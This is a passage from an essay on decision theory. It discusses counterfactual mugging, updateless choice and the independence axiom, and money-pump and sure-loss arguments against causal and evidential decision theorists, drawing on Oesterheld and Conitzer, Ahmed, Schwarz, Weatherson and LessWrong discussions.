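If the result is delayed by a month, the agent's best plan is to take 1A and sign the lease in the first question, and to take 2B and not sign in the second. If the result comes at once, the agent takes 1B and 2B. It maximises expected utility in both cases, provided we count the lease as part of the outcome.

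As with embarrassment about losing, the effect has to be large. The gain and loss from signing must add up to more than 0.36, over a third of the value of the top prize. But this explanation is easier to test, because a tester can announce the results immediately and see whether the pattern disappears.

The test is less conclusive when the agent's action is hard to observe. Ergin and Sarver's examples include buying durable goods that suit a particular future income, and even mental preparation. They prove that any preference for early resolution satisfying their axioms can be represented as if the agent took such a hidden action between two stages of a lottery. A preference for late resolution can likewise be interpreted as if a hostile opponent acted between the stages. That is why the agent in the game with Omega wants the coin to land after Omega has moved.

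The a/b game raises the question of whether we could ever call someone's preferences between policies irrational without knowing the game they were playing. We can if we know enough about what kind of game it is. Hostile replies alone can't make a mix of policies worth less than the average of its parts, and private planning alone can't make it worth more. If both might be present, the mix could be worth more or less than the average, so we can't use either limit to call the preferences irrational.

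### Counterfactual mugging

Omega's response to a policy can matter even if Omega isn't hostile. In 2009 Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to LessWrong, posed a problem called *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega tells you that it tossed a fair coin and got tails, and it asks you for $100. It would have given you $10,000 on heads, but only if it predicted that you would pay the $100 on tails. Omega is honest and never wrong, and you will never meet it again.

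Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. If you had known about the game in advance, you could have signed a contract to lose $1,000 if you refused. But you hear about it only after the coin has landed, and paying now costs $100 and brings you nothing.

People who take only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem on evidential grounds needn't pay here. The agent already knows the coin landed tails, so paying wouldn't be evidence that it will get a prize. Under both causal and evidential decision theory, the agent should keep the $100.

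In the usual argument for paying, you imagine that the coin had landed heads. Omega tells you that it would have given you $10,000, but it predicted that you would have refused to pay. You would then wish you were the kind of person who pays. As one commenter put it, someone who wants to be the sort of person who does X in situation Y had better do X when Y arises.

Another commenter gave a more ordinary example. A company is selling its last two $100 lottery tickets, one of which will win $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Several people thought you should pay him back, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But you will see Bob again, and you may want him to do such favours in future. It also isn't clear that Bob would have kept the winnings if he had expected you not to repay him. The example makes paying feel natural partly by bringing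 back the benefits that Nesov had removed.

The opposing argument is that giving up the $100 can't produce money in a branch that never happened. A commenter under Wei Dai's *Indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009) would keep the $100 "Because the game is over." Another commenter in that discussion compared two programming tasks. In the first, a program that prints "1" loses $100, so the right program prints "0". In the second, a program that prints "1" either wins $10,000 or loses $100, with equal probability, so the right program prints "1". On this view, there is no puzzle once we say which task the agent faces, and after tails it faces the first.

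Nesov answers that the agent doesn't need a separate program for each moment. Its original program could have included an instruction for tails that covers whatever the agent would do after learning the result. A program written before the toss would include the instruction to pay.

In a variant of the problem that makes refusing look worse, Omega tosses a coin and asks for $100 however it lands. It then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. Agents that always pay gain $9,900 whether the coin lands heads or tails, and agents that always refuse gain nothing. A refuser can still say that, after either result, paying would only have lost them $100, since the reward depends on what they would have done had the coin landed the other way. But their policy leaves them worse off in every case, the kind of loss that counts as a sign of irrationality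 in money-pump arguments.

As in Newcomb's problem, the agent might be a simulation run by Omega. Here, Omega runs the simulation after the coin lands heads. If the agent cares about the real person's winnings, causal decision theory then recommends paying whenever the probability of being the simulation is above 1/101. This argument doesn't apply if Omega predicts in some other way.

### How much trust and accuracy paying needs

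Paying can be the better policy even if Omega sometimes predicts wrongly. If Omega predicts correctly with probability q, whichever policy the agent has, the paying policy is worth ½ × (q × $10,000 − $100) and the refusing policy is worth ½ × (1 − q) × $10,000. Paying is better if q is above 0.505.

Trust is a more serious problem in practice. One commenter posted a message from "Omega" saying that the coin had landed tails and everyone reading owed $100, and another replied that they didn't believe it. A fraud would always report tails. A policy of paying everyone who asks has positive expected value only if more than 1% of the requests come from the real Omega.

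Another commenter invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega and asks for nothing. Suppose that a box contains No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. Before we open it, a policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − p) × $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000. Paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. (A commenter who did this calculation got 9/29, or about 0.31, by treating the $100 as a tenth of the prize.)

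A defender of paying might say that No-mega stops being relevant once Omega appears. But the opponent can reply that this uses information the agent learned later, and that if the agent may take account of having met Omega, it may also take account of the coin having landed tails.

The better defence is that No-mega was always unlikely. We have no more reason to expect a being that rewards refusers than one that rewards payers, so the two possibilities roughly cancel out, whereas Omega's offer is given in the problem. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the decision depend on the probabilities the agent assigned to these beings before it heard of them, and those may be hard to work out.

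### Updateless choice and independence

An updateless agent uses its original probabilities to find the best policy, still counting the possibilities that its observations have ruled out. It then takes the action that policy assigns to its situation, so it pays Omega in counterfactual mugging. A resolute agent sticks to a plan it has made. Nobody made a plan in counterfactual mugging, but an updateless agent follows the plan it would have made.

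Dai came to this idea through a different problem about independence. Someone copies you in your sleep, and you and the copy wake in identical rooms, each with three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, and button B gives them vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to receive a vaccine that works.

Suppose exactly one of the vaccines works and you don't know which. You and your copy will reason alike, so pressing A or B succeeds half the time, while pressing C always succeeds. But if you don't know whether you are the original, pressing C seems to be an even gamble between the effects of A and B. An expected-utility maximiser would never prefer that gamble to both A and B.

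Dai argues that independence makes sense for uncertainty about what the world is like, because only one possible world is actual, so what happens in the others shouldn't matter. When you are uncertain about where you are in the world, both places exist and can affect each other. The result "I get vaccine A" has no fixed utility, because its value depends on what the other copy gets. If we instead describe the result as what happens to both copies, the probability of being the original no longer affects the decision. Dai concludes that expected utility theory may not apply to this kind of uncertainty, and that such probabilities would need a new meaning in an extended theory.

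Nesov replied that the problem affects every kind of uncertainty, because agents in different possible worlds can in effect trade. Suppose a coin toss decides whether agent A or agent B will exist, and either agent could produce 1 unit of what it wants or 3 units of what the other wants. Before the toss, each agent's expected result is 0.5 units if each would help itself and 1.5 units if each would help the other. Nesov proposed evaluating whole strategies instead of separate actions. About two months later, Dai published a version of updateless decision theory that kept expected utility as a placeholder for handling uncertainty about mathematics.

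In a 2022 comment under *Why the focus on expected utility maximisers*, Scott Garrabrant calls expected-utility maximisation a theoretical mistake, which is a stronger claim than saying that people don't behave that way. As far as Garrabrant knows, every argument for utility assumes that after an observation the agent stops caring about the worlds where the observation went differently. Garrabrant thinks agents that are stable when they reflect on themselves keep caring about those worlds. The essay *On The Independence Axiom* treats the assumption Garrabrant identifies as formally the same as the branch-by-branch evaluation that independence requires, and concludes that we should abandon expected utility theory.

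Counterfactual mugging doesn't support that conclusion by itself. The policy of paying gives the agent an even chance of gaining $10,000 or losing $100, and the policy of refusing gives it nothing whichever way the coin lands. An agent that pays is choosing the policy with the higher expected payoff in money. Independence applies to gambles that have a part in common, and these two have none, because Omega's payment on heads depends on what the agent does on tails. If Omega paid $10,000 on heads regardless, both gambles would include that payment, and an updateless agent that values money would keep its $100, as independence requires.

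Garrabrant does have an example that violates independence. Alice and Bob are a couple choosing where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, but Bob may get a job in California, which he would like best of all. We can give them these utilities:

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1 | 0.1 |
| Boston | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| California | 0.5 | 1 |

To be fair to both, the couple ranks plans by multiplying Alice's expected utility by Bob's. If California is impossible, Boston scores 0.30 and Atlanta 0.10, so they choose Boston. If there is instead an 80% chance of the California job, the plan with Boston as the fallback scores 0.5 × 0.92 = 0.46, and the plan with Atlanta scores 0.6 × 0.82 = 0.492. They therefore choose Atlanta, although the chance of California is the same in both plans.

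If the job falls through, a trader might offer to change Atlanta to Boston for a penny. The couple will refuse, because Bob has already had his share of good prospects. Updateless choice protects them from the money pump, as a resolute plan would, but that doesn't show they were right to rank the plans by that rule. Some critics would let Bob compensate Alice for moving to Boston, which could leave both better off, though Garrabrant assumes that no efficient compensation is possible. Others doubt that a couple has preferences in the sense the axioms require. Anyone who refuses to pay Omega can also make the same complaint on Bob's behalf, that he didn't get the job and his earlier 80% chance of it does him no good in Atlanta.

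## When a predictor sells bets to a buyer it has predicted

An agent that takes both of Newcomb's boxes usually finds the opaque one empty, but it still leaves with $1,000. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes an offer that an agent accepts because it follows causal decision theory, and that costs it money it could have kept by declining.

In the Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two closed boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected the buyer not to take. Both believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75. The buyer values every dollar equally and has no randomising device that the seller can't predict.

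| The seller predicted | Box 1 holds | Box 2 holds |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | $0 | $3 |
| Box 2 | $3 | $0 |
| Neither | $3 | $3 |

In every row the boxes hold at least $3 between them. Whatever the buyer believes about the prediction, its expected values for the two boxes add up to at least $3, so at least one of them is $1.50 or more. Buying a box can't change what is inside, so a buyer that follows causal decision theory (a causal buyer) expects to gain at least 50 cents by buying that box.

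But the box the buyer chooses contains $3 only if the seller predicted wrongly, which happens a quarter of the time. The box therefore contains 75 cents on average, and the buyer loses an average of 25 cents. A buyer who follows evidential decision theory treats the purchase as evidence about the contents, so it expects this loss and declines both boxes. The causal buyer expects the loss only after it has paid.

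The seller doesn't need to be this accurate. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 instead of $3 in each box she fills. The causal buyer then values one of the boxes at $1.05 or more, but the box it takes holds 94.5 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare the offer to rock-paper-scissors, which most people play in patterns that an opponent can exploit. By October 2020, one online program had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds against people and won 61% more often than it lost.

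### Paying to avoid the offer

The Adversarial Offer costs the buyer money only on average, and the two theories calculate averages differently. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add an earlier step that makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. She doesn't try to predict whether the buyer will accept, and the buyer can't commit on Monday to what it will do on Tuesday.

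On Monday the causal buyer knows that it will buy a box on Tuesday if the sale goes ahead. It treats that purchase like any other future event, rather than as a choice it is making now, so it expects to lose 25 cents. It pays 20 cents to avoid that larger expected loss. This 20-cent loss is certain, although the buyer could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

For this to work, the agent has to follow causal decision theory only on Tuesday. An agent that followed evidential decision theory on Monday but expected to follow causal decision theory on Tuesday would also pay.

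The buyer resembles the sophisticated agent that paid a penny to lock Yudkowsky's switch. Both pay to stop themselves from doing something later that they could simply not do. Unlike that agent, the causal buyer satisfies the independence axiom. It has a utility function for money and would give consistent answers to Yudkowsky's two questions or to Allais's. Its problem is that it calculates expected utility with different probabilities on different days. On Monday it gives the box it will buy a 25% chance of containing $3, and on Tuesday it gives at least one box a chance of 50% or more.

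Nothing happens between Monday and Tuesday to justify the change. In the switch game, the first die had landed before the agent changed its mind. In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist would pay to commit to one box before being examined by the predictor and would take both boxes afterwards, but the examination explains the difference. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider the inconsistency between Monday and Tuesday much more serious because no such event explains it.

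The seller is honest about everything, yet the buyer would be safer distrusting her. Suppose the buyer assigns probability t to her having filled the boxes as she says, and otherwise thinks they are empty. One box is then worth at least 1.5 × t dollars to the buyer, so it must buy if t is above two thirds and may decline if t is lower.

The seller doesn't have to know more than the buyer, either. A third party could make the prediction, fill the boxes and give them to her closed. The seller offers both boxes whatever they contain, so her offer is no evidence of what's inside. The buyer's own choice is evidence, but a buyer that follows causal decision theory ignores it while choosing.

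A resolute buyer could avoid the certain loss. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a version of causal decision theory that on Tuesday follows the plan it would have committed to on Monday. Planning to refuse both offers is better than paying the 20 cents, so this buyer never pays to opt out. But it plans to buy a box, because the seller made her prediction on Sunday and no plan made on Monday can change what the boxes hold. It therefore still loses 25 cents on average, as in the original Adversarial Offer.

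The revised theory also leads to odd choices in other cases. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans the agent's brain on Friday, and the agent faces Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. The agent takes one box, because on Thursday it would have committed to doing so. If it had no decision to make about the peppermint on Thursday, it would take both boxes.

### Tossing a coin

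If the buyer can choose a box by flipping a fair coin that the seller can't predict, the box it gets contains $3 at least half the time. On average, the buyer then gains at least 50 cents and the seller loses money, so this is an excellent defence for a person who has a coin.

Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that causal decision theory gives the buyer no reason to toss the coin. With the contents fixed, a toss is worth the average of the two boxes, which is never more than the value of the better box. The buyer is willing to toss only if the boxes seem equally good, and even then it could just as well break the tie alphabetically. In the game where Omega responded to the agent's policy, randomizing was valuable because it changed Omega's response. The causal buyer treats the seller's prediction as fixed, so it expects no such benefit.

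The seller can also try to punish tossing by leaving both boxes empty whenever she predicts a toss. But a buyer that expects to toss may then think the boxes are empty and buy nothing, so she loses the sale. She would do better to watch the buyer and remove the money if she sees a coin. Tossing would then cause the boxes to be empty, so the causal buyer chooses a box deliberately and loses as before. The argument still works with this change, but the example is more complicated because the contents are no longer settled before the buyer acts.

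Some agents can't be unpredictable. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program and the seller has its source code, she can predict its choice by running it. A defender who insists that causal decision theorists are always unpredictable would have to say that no such program can follow the theory.

### Changing one's mind while deciding

The argument so far lets the buyer use whatever beliefs it had before it started to think. Many causal decision theorists say that it should keep updating them as it deliberates. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, summarises the procedure:

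1. Calculate the expected utility of each option using current beliefs.
2. Become a little more confident of choosing the best one.
3. Update beliefs about the world to match, and start again.

Deliberation ends when another round would change nothing. In the Adversarial Offer, leaning towards box 1 makes it more likely that the seller predicted box 1, which makes box 2 look better, and leaning towards box 2 likewise makes box 1 look better. The buyer therefore settles halfway between them. If the seller's mistakes are spread evenly over the other two options, the buyer gives each box a 56% chance of containing $3 and values it at about $1.69, which is more than its $1 price. Declining never becomes attractive, because at every stage one box seems to offer a profit of at least 50 cents.

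In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz thinks that deliberation should end in this state of indecision. On the version of causal decision theory he prefers, an option has to maximise expected utility at the time of choice, and none of the three does. A buyer about to take box 1 should expect the money to be in box 2, and a buyer about to decline should expect money in both. If the seller can't foresee how the indecision will end, the buyer profits on average, does better than an evidential decision theorist, and has no reason to pay the 20 cents on Monday.

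If the buyer can foresee it, even indecision is unstable. Schwarz suggests that declining may then be better than buying, or that rationality may neither permit nor forbid any of the options. Someone who knows that they will foolishly buy a box on Tuesday can reasonably pay to prevent it, as a person might pay to stay away from a casino. In that case, causal decision theory hasn't recommended a series of choices that add up to a certain loss.

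This is a good answer to the charge that the theory recommends losing money. But a predictable buyer still has to choose on Tuesday, and the theory no longer recommends a choice. Neal gives a similar defence for "Newcomb insurance", another problem with two successive decisions. He argues that only a far-fetched predictor, such as one that simulates thoughts, could create that problem, and that a causal decision theorist can resolve the resulting instability sensibly. His first point is hard to extend to the Adversarial Offer, which only requires a predictor slightly better than chance.

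Schwarz himself finds a case of Gallow's more troubling. The agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to exchange it for the next one (A for B, B for C, C for A). A predictor has put nothing in the box it expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the box after that, and a $100 debt in the box before. Suppose the agent has taken A. If it is going to keep A, A is probably empty and B probably holds $100. If it is going to switch, A probably holds the debt and B is probably empty. Either way, switching seems to gain $100 for a $60 fee, so here deliberation leads to a firm decision. With a perfect predictor, the agent always switches, ends up with an empty box and loses $60.

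An evidential decision theorist keeps the first box and breaks even. Schwarz replies that the predictor gave the evidential decision theorist a better box to begin with, as in Newcomb's problem. That is true, but the causal decision theorist could also have broken even if it had been the sort of agent that keeps the first box.

### Declining out of caution

Solomon's own defence draws on the Allais pattern. His main example is the Frustrater, a problem by Spencer and Wells. An envelope holds $40, and two boxes hold $100 between them. If the predictor expected the agent to take one of the boxes, the whole $100 is in the other. If it expected the agent to take the envelope, each box holds $50. The boxes are worth $50 on average whatever the agent believes, so an agent who follows ordinary causal decision theory never takes the envelope.

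Buchak's rule can give a different answer, because it lets an agent give extra weight to avoiding the worst result. Suppose the agent gives a chance p the weight p², and thinks there is a 50% chance that the predictor expected it to take the envelope and a 25% chance for each box. Each box is then worth only $31.25 under the rule, so the agent takes the envelope. Solomon concludes that the envelope appeals to people because they dislike risk. Causal decision theorists can therefore treat this preference as they treat the Allais pattern, by either accepting it as rational or explaining it away.

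Under the same rule, the cautious buyer in the Adversarial Offer pays $1 for a box that holds $3 when full only if it gives the box more than a 57.7% chance of being full, since 0.577² is about a third. It may well decline. To be sure of a sale, the seller must put in more than $4, because the buyer might give each box only a 50% chance, which it weights at a quarter. She still makes a profit if she is right more than 75% of the time, so caution makes the buyer harder to exploit but doesn't protect it from a very good predictor. At 90% accuracy, for example, she could put in $5. The buyer would value at least one box at $1.25 or more, pay $1 for it, and get 50 cents back on average.

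Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest another kind of caution, in which the buyer has no single estimate of which box is full. Suppose it takes seriously one estimate that gives box 1 only a 25% chance of containing money and another that gives box 2 only a 25% chance. If it judges each purchase by the less favourable estimate, it will buy neither box. It will still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that pays $1,000 more on any estimate.

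This seems to me the most promising repair, but its rule violates Savage's sure-thing principle. Economists use the same rule to explain why people avoid the unknown colours in Ellsberg's urn. Buchak's rule violates independence. With either rule, the causal buyer protects its money by giving up the kind of axiom that money-pump arguments were meant to support.

### Losing bets without a predictor

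Arif Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory is false* replaces the predictor with determinism, the doctrine that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. In the paper's example, Billy offers Suzie a choice of two bets on P, the proposition that the state of the world long ago determined that she would now take the second bet.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
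| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

If Suzie is sure that determinism is true, she knows that she will win $1 if she takes Bet 2, because P is then true, and lose $1 if she takes Bet 1, because P is then false. But P concerns the distant past, which she can't affect, and Bet 1 leaves her $9 better off than Bet 2 whether P is true or false. Under causal decision theory, she should therefore take Bet 1, even though she is certain to lose it and would be certain to win Bet 2.

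This case, known as Betting on the Past, produces a certain loss in a single decision, and a defender can't object that nobody could predict Suzie so well. However, Suzie has to take one of the bets. If she could refuse both, she would take Bet 1 only if she thought the chance of P was more than 1 in 11. She would refuse if she noticed that she was about to take Bet 1, whereas the causal buyer in the Adversarial Offer never sees a reason to refuse.

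In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, Schwarz objects that much of the story's persuasive force comes from its wording. If P is the claim that the past causes Suzie to take Bet 2, she can make it false by taking Bet 1, so causal decision theory also recommends Bet 2. The same is true if Billy settles the bets by watching what she does. The conflict arises only if P is a claim purely about the ancient state of the world. P is then in effect a prediction that she will take Bet 2, and Schwarz, who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, is inclined to take Bet 1. He prefers the view that there may be no fact about what she should do.

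Abram Demski's *Dutch-Booking CDT* uses a seller who does not predict the buyer. It starts from an old problem in which a traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death has predicted the choice and is waiting in the city it predicted. A causal decision theorist who is evenly torn between the cities thinks they have a 50% chance of surviving in either.

With the choice, a bookmaker offers the traveller a side bet that costs 1 unit of utility and pays 3 if they survive, so its expected profit seems to be half a unit. Once the traveller has chosen, they no longer expect to survive, and the bookmaker buys the bet back for half a unit, leaving them with a certain loss of half a unit. They may foresee the second trade, but the bookmaker will offer it whether or not they accept the first, so the first bet still looks profitable.

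The bookmaker in this example can guarantee the agent a loss without predicting anything or filling any boxes. The agent only has to expect one value from an act while choosing it and a different value given that it has chosen it. Demski concludes that the two expectations should be equal for any act the agent might actually perform. One commenter objected that adding a bet could change which act is best. Demski replied that much smaller bets would still guarantee a tiny loss.

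The argument is weaker against unlikely acts, because the less likely an act is, the less money the bookmaker can extract. It doesn't work against someone who is certain to take both of Newcomb's boxes. Either way of calculating gives them an expected $1,000 for taking both, and the theories differ only about what would happen if they took one.

### Can an evidential decision theorist be exploited?

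Evidential decision theory can also make people pay to restrict their own later choices. Suppose a participant in Newcomb's problem may look inside the opaque box before choosing, or pay a fee not to look. Wells points out in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* that an evidential decision theorist who looks will take both boxes whatever they see, because they then know what the opaque box contains. Since taking both boxes is evidence that the opaque box is empty, they would pay up to $799,000 to avoid looking if the predictor is right 90% of the time.

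They still end up richer than the causal decision theorist, so Wells constructs a case where they end up poorer. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent has to take the box but can either take it for free or pay $3,000 for it, and paying is obviously silly.

A predictor then guesses whether the agent will pay the $3,000, and sets a light:

- If the box contains the cheque and the predictor expects the agent not to pay, the light is on.
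- If the box contains the bill and the predictor expects the agent to pay, the light is off.
- In the other two cases, the toss of another fair coin decides.

The agent may look at the light for free, or pay $2,000 not to see it. With a perfect predictor, the evidential values are as follows, before any fee for not looking:

| | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
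| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |
| Light not seen | −$2,000 | $1,000 |

An evidential decision theorist who looks will pay the $3,000 whether the light is on or off. They foresee this, so they expect to lose $2,000 on average if they look. If they pay the $2,000 fee not to look, they will take the box for free and lose only $1,000 on average, so they pay to avoid free information. A causal decision theorist looks, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. The predictor hasn't favoured anyone, because the first coin alone determined what is in the box.

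Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, denies that Wells has found a single decision problem in which this happens. He distinguishes four problems that we could extract from the example, and argues that followers of evidential decision theory do at least as well in each. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, takes Ahmed's complaint to be that the two agents start with different evidence, since each knows which theory it will follow later. Weatherson replies that this is equally true in Newcomb's problem. It is also true of the opt-out offer, where only the causal buyer expects to buy a box on Tuesday. Anyone who accepts Ahmed's complaint should therefore put less weight on the certain loss of 20 cents and rely on the original Adversarial Offer instead.

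Weatherson avoids the complaint with a game in which the agent sees a fair coin land and then announces "Up" or "Down". A demon that has predicted the agent's strategy, but hasn't seen the coin, tries to guess how it landed. The agent's winnings are:

| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
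| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone says "Up". After tails, the evidential decision theorist says "Down", because the demon will have foreseen this and will guess correctly, which pays 44. Saying "Up" would pay an average of 34, because the demon would have foreseen that too and would be guessing at random. But since the agent's answers reveal how the coin landed, the demon also guesses correctly after heads, so the agent averages 42.

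Some causal theories, including Gallow's, recommend "Up" after tails as well. The demon then learns nothing, and the agent averages 127. Other causal theories agree with evidential decision theory here. Weatherson describes nine theories that all recommend taking both of Newcomb's boxes but disagree about problems like this one, so an argument against "causal decision theory" may not apply to all of them.

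The Sleeping Beauty problem has also produced losses for both sides. In the problem, researchers wake Beauty once if a coin lands heads and twice if tails, and she can't remember an earlier awakening. "Halfers" say that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/2, and "thirders" say 1/3. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) adds a sure-loss argument against thirders who follow causal decision theory to existing ones against causal halfers and evidential thirders. These arguments don't apply to evidential halfers, but Conitzer had already described a variant in 2015 in which evidential decision theorists are inconsistent over time.

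Weatherson doesn't think that his game refutes evidential decision theory. If the prize of 400 were below 60, the evidential decision theorist would make more money than Gallow's follower, though neither would choose differently. Which of them makes more money can therefore depend on a number that has no bearing on the decision they disagree about. The Adversarial Offer is harder to dismiss in this way, because the buyer could have kept its dollar and loses money by making the choice its theory recommends.
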